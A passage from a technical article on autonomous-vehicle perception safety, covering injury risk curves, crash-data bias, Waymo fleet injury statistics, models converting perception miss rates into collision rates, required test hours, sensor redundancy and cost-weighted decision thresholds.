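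This is the delta-v of vehicle 2, where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, v₁ and v₂ are the impact speeds, and φ is the angle between the directions of travel. If a car hits a stationary car of equal mass at 38 km/h, each has a delta-v of 19 km/h. A pedestrian hit at the same speed has a delta-v close to the full 38 km/h because she weighs so much less than the car.

The European Commission points out that pedestrians and cyclists have no metal frame, seat belt or airbag to absorb some of the energy of a crash. For people inside a car, protection depends on the direction of the impact. The engine compartment provides a crumple zone in a frontal crash, but in a side impact, an occupant on the struck side has little more than a door between them and the other vehicle.

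Many studies compare road users by the speed at which the risk of an MAIS 3+ injury reaches 10%. MAIS is the highest AIS grade among a person's injuries, so MAIS 3+ means at least one serious injury. ISO 26262 suggests the same 10% risk as the boundary for severity class S2. *Exploration of vehicle impact speed* (Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues, 2016) puts the threshold at about 20 km/h for pedestrians and 55 km/h for rear-end crashes between cars. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review of injury risk curves by the British charity the Road Safety Foundation, includes thresholds from a 2022 study by Lubbe and colleagues. Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues calculated a third set in *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo.

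| Speed for a 10% risk of MAIS 3+ | Jurewicz and colleagues | Lubbe and colleagues, 2022 | *TARGET setting for high severity collisions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian** | 20 km/h | 29 km/h | 34 km/h |
| **Cyclist** | – | 44 km/h | 49 km/h |
| **Motorcyclist** | – | 48 km/h | 49 km/h |
| **Car occupant, head-on or frontal (closing speed)** | 60 km/h | 112 km/h | 99 km/h |

Closing speed is the speed at which the two vehicles approach each other, so 60 km/h means 30 km/h each.

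These thresholds suggest that a single speed threshold for "severe" collisions cannot suit every road user. For a pedestrian, the 30 km/h boundary that Oboril and colleagues use is close to the two newer thresholds. For a rear-end crash between cars, it is well below both Jurewicz and colleagues' threshold of 55 km/h and the Waymo paper's of 126 km/h. An engineer who uses the 30 km/h rule for both would overstate the danger of failing to detect a car compared with failing to detect a pedestrian.

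Cyclists seem to be hurt less badly than pedestrians when a car hits them at the same speed. According to the Road Safety Foundation, Lubbe and colleagues speculated that helmets and fitness may help, and that cyclists' injuries may come more from the fall than from the car.

### Disagreement between curves

In the braking example, the pedestrian is hit at 29 km/h. That speed is well above the 10% threshold from Jurewicz and colleagues, exactly at the one from Lubbe and colleagues, and below the one from the Waymo paper. Much of the difference between the thresholds may come from the age of the data. Jurewicz and colleagues used a pedestrian curve based on crashes in the 1960s and 1970s, which they recommend replacing. The other two thresholds come from more recent German crashes.

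Estimates of the risk of death also vary. A British model reviewed by the Road Safety Foundation puts a pedestrian's risk at 7% at 30 mph (48 km/h), while interpolating the US results above gives about 19%. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, puts it at 15% at 50 km/h. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2011) warns against applying old US curves to the present, because the walking population, vehicle design and medical care have changed. It also doubts that European curves apply in the United States, where vehicles differ in type and size.

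Age strongly affects risk within a single study. In Lubbe and colleagues' 2022 results, the 10% threshold for a motorcyclist is 48 km/h at age 37 but about 30 km/h at age 65. In the US study, a 70-year-old pedestrian has about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit at a higher speed. A detector with equal recall for all adults will therefore cause more expected harm where a larger share of pedestrians are old.

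A curve based on impact speed also covers only part of some crashes. For the San Francisco crash, a pedestrian curve evaluated at the Cruise car's impact speed would leave out the Nissan's earlier impact and the dragging. The British pedestrian model included only people hit by the front of a car, so it is of little use for estimating the risk when a car clips someone while passing.

### Crashes missing from the data

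Crash databases leave out many crashes in which nobody was hurt. GIDAS includes only crashes with a suspected injury, and the main US databases include only those with damage bad enough for a tow truck. A curve fitted directly to such data gives the risk of injury at a given speed among crashes that met the entry condition. An engineer estimating the harm from a perception error needs the risk for any impact at that speed.

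Lubbe and colleagues estimated how much this matters for car occupants. They assumed that GIDAS misses few fast crashes, because these nearly always injure someone. Of the uninjured occupants, they therefore kept only those in crashes above a cut-off speed c. They fitted an exponential distribution with rate λ to those impact speeds and extended it down to zero. This gives an estimated e^(λc) − 1 uninjured occupants below c for each one above it.

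For crashes into the side where the occupant sits, c was 36 km/h and λ was 0.09, so each recorded case represents about 25 slower ones. This estimate is based on only 17 recorded cases, and the 95% interval for λ corresponds to between 5 and 107 slower crashes per recorded case. The researchers included this uncertainty in the curves by repeating the fit with 50 different sets of estimated crashes.

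Adding the missing crashes changed the thresholds considerably:

| Impact speed at which the risk reaches 10% | All crashes | Suspected-injury crashes only |
|---|---|---|
| **Head-on, MAIS 2+** | 25 km/h | 5 km/h |
| **Head-on, MAIS 3+** | 75 km/h | 120 km/h |
| **Occupant's side, MAIS 2+** | 45 km/h | 25 km/h |
| **Occupant's side, MAIS 3+** | 70 km/h | 140 km/h |

Slow crashes enter the sample only if they seem to have hurt someone, so the sample overstates risk at low speeds. This makes the fitted curve too flat, so it understates risk at high speeds. The two MAIS 3+ comparisons don't support the Road Safety Foundation's description of the difference at higher speeds as marginal.

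Even the corrected thresholds are uncertain. Only 12 of the 441 occupants in the side crashes had injuries of MAIS 3 or above. The sample also excludes unbelted occupants and cars with poor crash-test ratings, so the risk in ordinary traffic is probably higher.

Pedestrian curves can have the same bias. The British model covers only reported injury collisions, and the Road Safety Foundation says this overstates the risk below about 15 mph (24 km/h). The 17 km/h impact after one missed frame is in that range. An engineer who relies on such a curve may give too much weight to very short delays.

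### Putting injuries on one scale

To calculate expected harm, an engineer needs a weight for each possible injury, and the choice of weights can change which of two errors counts as worse. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that one kind of perception error leads to ten broken legs among 30-year-olds, all MAIS 3, and another leads to two deaths among 80-year-olds. Each broken leg reduces quality of life by 5% for 50 years, and each person who died would have lived another 9 years in good health. Measured in quality-adjusted life years, the first error is worse, with 25 lost against 18. On a monetary scale that sets a death at 100 units and an MAIS 3 injury at 10, the second error is worse, at 200 units against 100.

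| Scale | Ten broken legs | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **People with MAIS 3+ injuries** | 10 | 2 |
| **Deaths** | 0 | 2 |
| **Healthy life-years lost** | 25 | 18 |
| **Monetary units** | 100 | 200 |

The broken legs are worse by the first and third measures, and the deaths are worse by the other two.

A severity threshold needs the fewest assumptions, and most of the published curves use one. It counts a broken thigh and a death equally and leaves out injuries below the threshold. The Road Safety Foundation notes that some life-changing leg injuries are only MAIS 2, and that even a MAIS 1 neck injury can have long-term effects. AIS grades the threat to life, which doesn't predict lasting disability well. Swedish researchers therefore sometimes count injuries that cause a permanent medical impairment of at least 1%.

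Life-years include lasting disability, but someone has to decide how much of a healthy year each disability takes away. Life-years also give less weight to the deaths of older people, who are the most likely to die in a given impact. Measuring harm in money lets engineers compare injuries with repair costs and delays, but the total can hide who was hurt, since enough small repair bills add up to the same amount as a death. The prices put on injuries and deaths also depend on the method used. Prices based on lost earnings give retired people much less weight than prices based on what people would pay to reduce their risk.

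An engineer can check how much the choice of scale matters by ranking the same detectors on several scales. If the ranking stays the same, the exact values on the scale are unimportant.

### Injury crashes on the road

Automated vehicles now drive far enough for researchers to count injury crashes directly. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies that operate automated driving systems to report crashes within set deadlines. According to Waymo, this requirement covers every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, as well as many with only minor damage. Reports give the highest injury severity in the crash but not the number of people hurt at each level. Because a crash that seriously injures four people is recorded at the same severity as a crash that seriously injures one person, researchers cannot calculate total harm from these reports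 alone.

Waymo compares its own reports with police records of human-driven cars in the same areas. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
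| **Any reported injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| **Airbag deployment in any vehicle** | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. All these figures include crashes that were other people's fault.

The first row depends on very few events. Waymo's rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts about 58. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exact. The estimated reduction was 92% in an earlier Waymo update and 94% in Waymo (2026), which covered about 220 million miles. One more serious crash would lower the current figure by nearly two percentage points. For crashes with any injury, the range is much narrower, roughly 79% to 85%, because the count is about 180.

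Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its reductions in those categories. It weights the human data towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not by time of day, and it leaves out freeways. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents current human driving rather than careful human driving.

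Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by counting crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both. A typical police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and the human mileage total includes the miles driven by all of them. Comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would therefore make its crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

Waymo both runs the fleet and analyzes the data, although it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. Independent criticism is limited so far. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised concerns about an earlier edition because the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance and because catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

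### Why fleet data cannot grade a network

The reductions are strong evidence that Waymo's whole service injures fewer people per mile than average human driving in the same areas, but they don't measure how good its perception networks are. A second sensor, or a planner that approaches crossings slowly, can make up for late detections. The cars are designed to follow the speed limit, which lowers impact speeds, and they can request help from a remote human. Sometimes they carry no passengers, so fewer people can be hurt. The published rates also combine several generations of software and hardware.

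Crash types do not separate these causes either. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, about half of its total, compared with 169 expected from the benchmark. In some, the Waymo car could have braked for an object that was not there, and in others, a distracted driver could have hit a Waymo car that had stopped correctly. If a Waymo car brakes for a false alarm and two vehicles behind it collide without touching it, Waymo leaves that crash out of the comparison, because police data would not list an untouched car as involved.

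Differences between networks would also take too long to measure this way, because engineers would replace the networks many times before cars had driven enough miles. Suppose perception errors cause 10% of Waymo's injury crashes and a new network halves that number. The injury crash rate would fall by 5%, from 0.67 to about 0.64 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level, cars using each network would have to drive about 9 billion miles, more than 30 times Waymo's total so far.

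If investigators have the vehicle's recordings of a crash, they can replay the scene with the perception error corrected and calculate whether the car would have stopped or hit at a lower speed. They can then use an injury risk curve to estimate the difference in harm. The estimate depends on the planner used in the replay and on the choice of curve.

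## Calculating a collision rate from an error rate

Replaying a crash can show how much harm a single perception error added. Engineers also need to know how often such errors will cause a crash, preferably before the vehicle carries anyone. In 2022, Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye published a model that multiplies the rate of perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision.

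### Error rate times danger

For one type of road and one range of speeds, the collision rate is

λ = λ₁ × p₁ + λ₂ × p₂

Here λ₁ is the number of Type I errors per hour (those that overstate danger) and λ₂ is the number of Type II errors per hour (those that understate it). p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the traffic at that moment turns the error into a collision. The mean time between failures (MTBF), here the average driving time between collisions, is 1 / λ. For example, if a vehicle makes no Type I errors and one Type II error per 1,000 hours, and 20% of its Type II errors end in a collision, its MTBF is 5,000 hours.

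Error rates and traffic both vary with the road and the speed, so the full model is a weighted sum:

λ = Σ_m p(m) × Σ_i p(i | m) × [ λ₁ × p₁ + λ₂ × p₂ ]

p(m) is the share of driving time spent in mission profile m, such as motorway driving, and p(i | m) is the share of that time spent in speed range i. The four quantities in the brackets have their own values for each combination. Engineers can add further branches, for instance for the duration of a false alarm, but each branch needs its own data. Where data are scarce, Oboril and colleagues recommend fewer and broader speed ranges.

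Oboril and colleagues leave planning errors out of the sum because they consider a planner that follows RSS safe as long as perception is correct.

### Five misses per 100,000 hours

The benchmark is human driving on German motorways. In 2019, vehicles covered 252.8 billion kilometres on these roads and had 19,980 crashes with severe or fatal injuries. At an average of 100 km/h, that is 2.5 billion hours of driving, or one such crash per 126,500 hours, which Oboril and colleagues round to 130,000. They suggest a target 10 to 100 times better for automated vehicles.

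To estimate p₂, they used HighD, a collection of 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. They counted a situation as dangerous for a miss if the car ahead was braking, or if the car behind could reach it within 5 seconds. They considered only cars following each other in a lane, and assumed that the miss rate is the same at all speeds. The model then reduces to the miss rate times a single weighting factor:

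| Speed range | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80–100 km/h** | 23.4% | 30.8% | 0.072 |
| **100–130 km/h** | 64.0% | 17.6% | 0.113 |
| **130–180 km/h** | 12.6% | 11.5% | 0.014 |
| **All** | 100% | | 0.199 |

The paper's results use 0.199 for this factor, so about one severe miss in five ends in a severe collision. Its text prints 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone. To match a human driver at one severe crash per 100,000 hours, the vehicle can have at most 0.00001 / 0.199 ≈ 0.00005 severe misses per hour, or 5 per 100,000 hours. The limit is 4 per 100,000 hours if the human crash rate is not rounded. To be ten times better than the rounded rate, the vehicle can have at most 5 severe misses per million hours.

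This calculation assigns the whole allowance to misses. If planning errors, false alarms and lane changes together caused half as many severe crashes as human drivers do, the allowance would fall from 5 misses per 100,000 hours to 2.5. The weighting factor is also uncertain. Oboril and colleagues cite an earlier study of motorway driving that put the share of dangerous time at about 45%, which would lower the original allowance of 5 to about 2.

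### One collision every 0.4 hours

The model can also convert a measured error rate into a collision rate. In the test of the lidar detector PointPillars, 17 of 25,200 frames (0.07%) contained a severe miss. The recording lasted 1.4 hours, so the rate is 17 / 1.4 = 12.1 severe misses per hour, which the paper misprints as 12.1 per second. Multiplying this by 0.199 gives 2.4 severe collisions per hour, or about one every 0.4 hours. The miss rate is about 240,000 times the allowed rate.

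This result illustrates the method but is weak evidence about real vehicles, because the test used a single academic detector. Waymo's robotaxis had about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is one per 4.5 million hours. Few newer hourly rates of severe misses are available for either commercial or academic systems.

The calculation also combines data from different kinds of road. The probabilities of danger come from motorways, but the detector's errors come from recordings by Lyft, because Oboril and colleagues found no public perception dataset for motorways that was large enough.

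### Frames, traffic and independence

Oboril and colleagues treat every frame as a new situation, though they say they plan to account for how long errors last. For now, their calculated time between collisions depends on the frame rate of the camera or lidar. The Lyft recordings have 5 frames a second. At 10 frames a second, the same gaps in detection would contain about 34 bad frames, and the calculated time would halve, although the vehicle would be no more dangerous.

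Counting separate misses avoids this problem. There were only three, or 2.1 per hour, which gives one collision every 2.3 hours. With so few events, a standard 95% interval for the count gives a time between collisions of 0.8 to 11 hours. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) argues that the danger usually comes from a pattern of errors over time, so some of the three misses might also have been harmless.

The choice of unit also affects how much a test can prove, because neighbouring frames are not independent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines whether performance targets for a lidar detector apply across different conditions. Most comparisons were conclusive when the analysis counted frames, but almost none were when it counted whole recorded sequences.

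Multiplying λ by p is correct only if errors and dangerous situations occur independently, and they probably do not. Heavy spray, for instance, can hide a car and also lengthen the distance needed to stop. If misses were five times as frequent in dangerous situations as in other driving, and the overall miss rate were unchanged, there would be 2.8 times as many collisions as the model predicts. In the worst case, every miss occurs in a dangerous situation, and the collision rate is five times the prediction.

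A miss counts as severe only if the object is close enough ahead to matter, and the danger factor then discounts severe misses by the share of all driving time spent close to another car. The two terms are therefore dependent, and the calculation partly discounts for closeness twice. On the other hand, Oboril and colleagues assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary, which overstates the danger because most vehicles on a motorway are moving. They suggest treating stationary obstacles as a separate branch with its own probability.

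Oboril and colleagues' danger factor also depends on how closely people follow each other. About 87% of it comes from time spent behind a slower or nearby car holding a constant speed. When they calculate the time to collision, they assume that the car behind might accelerate at 2 m/s², so two cars at the same speed count as dangerously close if the gap is under 25 metres. An automated vehicle that keeps a longer gap would avoid much of this time. If it avoided all of it, the factor would fall to about 0.026 and the allowance would rise to 39 misses per 100,000 hours.

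Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds in the HighD recordings of human driving still changed considerably with each recording they added, and concluded that the dataset does not adequately represent German motorway traffic.

### When false alarms matter

The motorway calculation leaves out Type I errors because a short false alarm cannot slow the vehicle much. One second of braking at 8 m/s² lowers its speed by 29 km/h, just under the 30 km/h difference that Oboril and colleagues treat as the boundary for severe injury.

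A longer false alarm is much more dangerous. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for three seconds, and a driver 25 metres behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. When the second driver starts to brake, the gap has shrunk to 16 metres and the speed difference is 43 km/h. That difference stays the same while both brake, so the second vehicle hits the first at a relative speed of 43 km/h.

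False alarms can also matter if they are frequent enough. If a miss has a 20% chance of causing a severe collision and a false alarm has a 0.1% chance, both add the same risk when false alarms are 200 times as frequent as misses. An engineer who lowers the confidence threshold to remove the last few misses may increase false alarms by this much. The 30 km/h boundary is also too high if the vehicle behind is a motorcycle whose rider may fall, or if the automated vehicle is a shuttle bus with standing passengers.

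*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a worked example from ISO 21448 in which false alarms are the main concern. An automatic emergency braking system may brake when nothing is in the way, which can cause a collision from behind or make people in the vehicle fall. The example therefore requires that unintended braking be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The system only assists a driver, who can still brake if it misses an obstacle, whereas unintended braking creates a new danger. In a vehicle without a driver, no one is there to brake when the system misses an obstacle.

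### Following a hazard over time

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from Intel and City, University of London, accounts for how long a hazard lasts. It models driving as movement between six states: normal driving with no hazard, a detected hazard, an overlooked hazard, a hazard detected late, a false alarm, and an accident. When a hazard appears, the vehicle either detects it or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may disappear, cause an accident, or be detected late. A hazard detected late may still cause an accident. The calculation stops when an accident occurs.

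They took the timing of hazards from HighD, using only speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. On average, a hazard lasted 4.2 seconds, and the next one began 18 seconds after it ended, so hazards were present for about 19% of driving time. This is close to the 17.6% that Oboril and colleagues found for the same speeds with similar data and a similar definition.

Popov and colleagues then calculated the probability of at least one severe accident in 9,100 hours, which is about a year of non-stop driving:

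| Failure | Probability of an accident in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|
| **Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000** | Almost 2% |
| **Perception overlooks 5 hazards in 10,000** | 8% |
| **The vehicle responds wrongly to 1 correctly detected hazard in 1 million, causing an accident** | More than 80% |

The last row gives a reason to include planning errors in a collision model. At these rates, a vehicle meets about 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours, so even a planner that makes only one fatal mistake per million hazards would probably make one in that time. Engineers could ignore planning errors only if a safety check on the planner were almost perfect.

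The figures for perception depend mainly on the assumed probability that a missed hazard causes an accident. Popov and colleagues chose values that imply a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000. Oboril and colleagues count only misses that could cause a severe collision, and assume that one in five does. In the 2022 hazard model, a vehicle that misses 1 hazard in 10,000 misses about 1,600 per 100,000 hours, but has an accident only about once in 500,000 hours. For the same accident rate, Oboril and colleagues would allow one potentially severe miss per 100,000 hours.

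Two other findings of the hazard model also follow from its inputs. Popov and colleagues increased the average time a hazard goes unnoticed from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, and the probability of an accident hardly changed. They conclude that engineers can estimate this delay less precisely than the other inputs. But they had fixed the probability of an accident separately from the delay, so a longer delay could not make one more likely. In reality, a car that brakes later hits at a higher speed. They also found that false alarms barely matter, but they had assumed that at most 1 in 100,000 causes an accident.

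*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) adds junctions, two speed classes and two grades of accident. The model combines three properties (at a junction or not, fast or slow, braking or not) into eight states. Recordings of human traffic at up to 80 km/h are used to estimate how often vehicles move between these states. The values for how long the perception system misses a hazard still come from the 2022 work, which used PointPillars and the Lyft data.

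In the 2025 model, an accident is serious if the vehicle is travelling faster than 15 m/s (54 km/h) and minor otherwise. The researchers chose this boundary for collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. It would not work for pedestrians, who face a high risk of severe injury below that speed.

### Limits per decision and per distance

A simpler calculation starts from the death rate. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Lala, 2021), a talk on benchmarks for machine perception, gives the US rate as 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. If the perception system makes 10 safety-critical decisions an hour, as on a clear motorway, the tolerable miss rate is 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ per decision. At 100 decisions an hour, as in city traffic or snow, it is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. Both cases allow 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, or one per 1.8 million hours.

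Lala considers a miss rate of 0.01% to 0.1% excellent for most machine-learning systems. At 100 decisions an hour, even 0.01% means one critical miss every 100 hours, a rate 18,000 times the limit.

Lala's limit is about 70 times stricter than the 4 misses per 100,000 hours that follow from the unrounded German baseline. A factor of 14 comes from counting deaths, where Oboril and colleagues count all severe crashes, which are more frequent. The remaining factor of 5 comes from Lala's assumption that every miss in a critical decision is fatal. He also assumes that perception failures cause all deaths in human driving. If they cause only some, the limit would be stricter still.

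Yu and colleagues set a separate limit on misses for each distance, because a single limit would ignore how distance affects risk. They start from a target of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, based on US data, and use recorded traffic to estimate how often a one-second miss would cause a collision. They then choose the limits that meet the target with the least testing. The limit is 0.5 misses per 100,000 hours for objects within 25 metres and 156 for objects at 175 to 200 metres. They add the risks from different errors as if no two ever coincided, so the total can be too high but not too low.

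For position errors, they limit the speed of the resulting collision. If a vehicle travels at 130 km/h behind a car travelling at 80 km/h, both brake at 6 m/s² and the highest acceptable collision speed is 50 km/h, the estimated position of the car ahead may be wrong by up to 17 metres. This permitted error depends heavily on the collision speed they accept. At 30 km/h, the boundary that Oboril and colleagues use, the braking formula for late detection gives about 6 metres. A limit of 50 km/h would also be far too high for collisions with pedestrians.

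Yu and colleagues then divide the limits between the camera and the lidar by Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the average amount they add across every order in which the players could join. Suppose a tracker misses 10% of objects. Correcting the camera's misses alone lowers this to 8%, correcting the lidar's alone lowers it to 5%, and correcting both lowers it to 4%. Correcting the camera's misses therefore lowers the rate by 2 percentage points if done first and 1 if done second, so the camera's Shapley value is 1.5. Correcting the lidar's lowers it by 5 points if done first and 4 if done second, so the lidar's value is 4.5.

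In a test with a real tracker, the lidar detector's miss rate affected the tracker's misses nearly eight times as much as the camera detector's did, and the accuracy of the lidar's bounding boxes mattered most. Developers can use these results to see where improvement will help most, but the values apply only to that tracker and those detectors.

The method's final check is invalid because it compares a rate per frame with a limit per hour. Yu and colleagues report 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ misses per frame and conclude that this meets a limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At 10 frames a second, their result is about 5 missed frames per hour, almost a million times the limit. Their counts of missed frames imply a rate about nine times lower, still far above the limit. The test set of 5,793 frames covers less than 10 minutes, which is too short to verify a limit of one miss in 170,000 hours.

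Converted to the same unit, the four approaches give these figures:

| Source | Crash rate | Misses per 100,000 hours | Chance that a miss ends in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oboril and colleagues** | One severe crash per 100,000 hours | 5 | 20% |
| **Popov and colleagues, 2022** | One severe accident per 500,000 hours | 1,600 | About 0.01% |
| **Lala** | One death per 1.8 million hours | 0.055 | 100% |
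| **Yu and colleagues** | One accident per 1.5 million hours | 0.5 (under 25 m) to 156 (175–200 m) | Depends on distance |

The numbers of misses differ by a factor of about 30,000, mostly because the sources define a "miss" differently, from briefly overlooking a hazard to making an error that always kills. A manufacturer cannot compare a limit from one source with a miss rate based on another source's definition.

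### Sixty thousand hours without a miss

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its perception system has at most 5 severe misses per 100,000 hours. If misses occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05 when λ is exactly at the limit:

T = ln(20) / λ = 3.0 / 0.00005 ≈ 60,000 hours

The required 60,000 hours equal nearly seven years of non-stop driving for one vehicle, or 75 days for 100 vehicles driving eight hours a day. A single severe miss raises the requirement to about 95,000 hours. Directly showing a collision rate of one per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a collision. Counting severe misses is therefore five times faster, but only if the danger factor of 0.199 is right and someone can identify every severe miss in the 2.2 billion frames recorded over 60,000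 hours at 10 frames a second.

A system that just meets the limit will nearly always fail this test. A system whose true rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of completing 60,000 hours without a severe miss. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is only 74%. A new version of the network may have different weaknesses, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the test or justify reusing the old results.

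Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 uses the same statistical model in its emergency braking example. They also quote a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. If engineers instead derived the test distance for higher levels of automation as they do for Level 2, it would be too long to drive.

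Simulation can reduce the amount of driving needed by leaving out the uneventful parts. In HighD, dangerous situations make up about a fifth of the time, so 300,000 hours of ordinary driving contain about 60,000 hours of them. A simulator could produce just those hours on many computers at once, without assuming that errors and danger are independent. But this only helps if simulated sensor data cause the same misses as real data. If the simulator renders low sun badly, the detector may pass thousands of simulated hours and still miss objects in real low sun.

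Engineers also need to know how often each simulated situation occurs on real roads, and they cannot simulate a situation that nobody has thought of. For such situations, ISO 21448 recommends methods that include exploring real traffic and long-term fleet tests. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed published ways to shorten road testing and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could completely replace road testing.

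### Redundant sensors

Redundant sensors seem to reduce testing time much more. Suppose a vehicle meets 100 situations an hour in which a miss would be severe. To stay within 5 severe misses per 100,000 hours, it can miss at most 1 in 2 million. If it has two sensors that fail independently and brakes when either one reports an object, each sensor can miss 1 in 1,400, because 1,400 × 1,400 is about 2 million. Testers can show this for each sensor with about 4,200 situations, which takes 42 hours of driving instead of 60,000 hours.

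This saving is possible only if the two sensors' misses are independent. If just 1% of each sensor's misses have a cause that also makes the other sensor miss, such as heavy snow, both sensors miss about 15 in 2 million, which is 15 times the limit. A 42-hour test would contain about three misses by each sensor and almost certainly no joint miss, so it could not detect a shared cause this rare. To measure joint misses directly, testers would still need the full 60,000 hours.

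Yu and colleagues acknowledge that common factors may influence both camera and lidar failures, and leave the joint probability to future research. Lala points out that different sensors complement each other well in detecting objects, but that this redundancy helps less with classification, which relies most on machine learning. Two networks trained on similar examples may both fail to recognise a person in an unusual posture, even if their sensors work differently.

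Redundancy can also add false alarms. A vehicle that brakes whenever either of two sensors reports an object responds to the false alarms of both. If it has three sensors and brakes only when at least two report an object, a false alarm from one sensor alone doesn't trigger braking, but the vehicle misses any object that at least two sensors miss. If each sensor independently misses 1 in 1,400 objects, the vehicle misses about 3 in 2 million.

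Engineers can easily measure each sensor's misses across a fleet by recording every case in which one sensor reports an object and another does not. Joint misses, in which no sensor reports the object, produce no such disagreement. Engineers can find some of them afterwards if the object appears in later frames, by tracing its path back to the moment when every sensor missed it.

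## Loss functions that weight errors by severity

The collision models above take the network's errors as given. Engineers can also try to change which errors the network makes. They assign each kind of error a weight based on its severity, then use the weights either in training or in the rule that turns the network's output into a decision.

### Choosing the label with the lowest expected cost

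A cost matrix gives the cost of each pair of true and predicted label. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the rule for using one: choose the label with the lowest expected cost. If C(i, j) is the cost of output i when the truth is j, and P(j | x) is the probability that input x shows j, the expected cost of output i is

cost(i) = Σ_j P(j | x) × C(i, j)

Here is a small matrix with invented costs:

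| | True: pedestrian | True: pole | True: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output: pedestrian** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Output: pole** | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| **Output: nothing** | 100 | 20 | 0 |

If an image crop has a 5% probability of showing a pedestrian, 70% of showing a pole and 25% of showing nothing, the expected loss is 0.95 for the label "pedestrian", 3.25 for "pole" and 19 for "nothing", so "pedestrian" has the lowest expected loss even though it is the least probable label.

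With only two classes, the rule becomes a threshold. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is present, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct labels cost nothing. Reporting a pedestrian has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Reporting is at least as cheap if

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the weights given to misses and false alarms. If a miss has 100 times the weight of a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If both have the same weight, it is 50%, which minimises the misclassification rate.

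Elkan also allows the cost to differ from one example to the next. When a bank approves a fraudulent card payment, for instance, it loses the amount of that payment. In driving, the cost of a miss depends on speed and distance. The braking example from earlier gives the extra risk of a severe injury (AIS 4 or above) when perception reports a pedestrian half a second late. If needless braking is as bad as a 0.2% chance of such an injury (an invented figure), the thresholds are:

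| Car's speed | Pedestrian steps out at | Risk added by the delay | Report if probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 km/h** | 12 m | 22% | 0.9% |
| **30 km/h** | 4.3 m | 12% | 1.6% |
| **30 km/h** | 12 m | 0% | No need to report yet |

### Changing the threshold or changing the training

An engineer who wants to apply a cost ratio of 100 to 1 can train the network as usual and lower the threshold to 1%. The alternative is to multiply the training loss by 100 for every crop that shows a pedestrian and keep the threshold at 50%. In theory the two give the same decisions. For inputs that show a pedestrian with true probability p, the average weighted cross-entropy of an output q is

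−[ w × p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q) ]

where w is the weight on pedestrians. This is lowest at

q = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

With w = 100 and p = 1/101, q is exactly 0.5, so the weighted network outputs 50% for crops where the ordinary network outputs about 1%.

However, the weighted network's outputs are no longer probabilities. It outputs 84% for a crop that has a 5% chance of showing a pedestrian. If another engineer later lowers its threshold to 1% as well, this applies the cost ratio a second time, and the system reports pedestrians at true probabilities as low as 0.01%.

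Elkan examined older learning methods, naive Bayes classifiers and decision trees, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* limits this advice to models that can represent the true probabilities, for which moving the decision threshold is optimal given enough data. Otherwise, the best model depends on the cost ratio, and weighted training is preferable because the cost weights influence where a small network makes its unavoidable errors.

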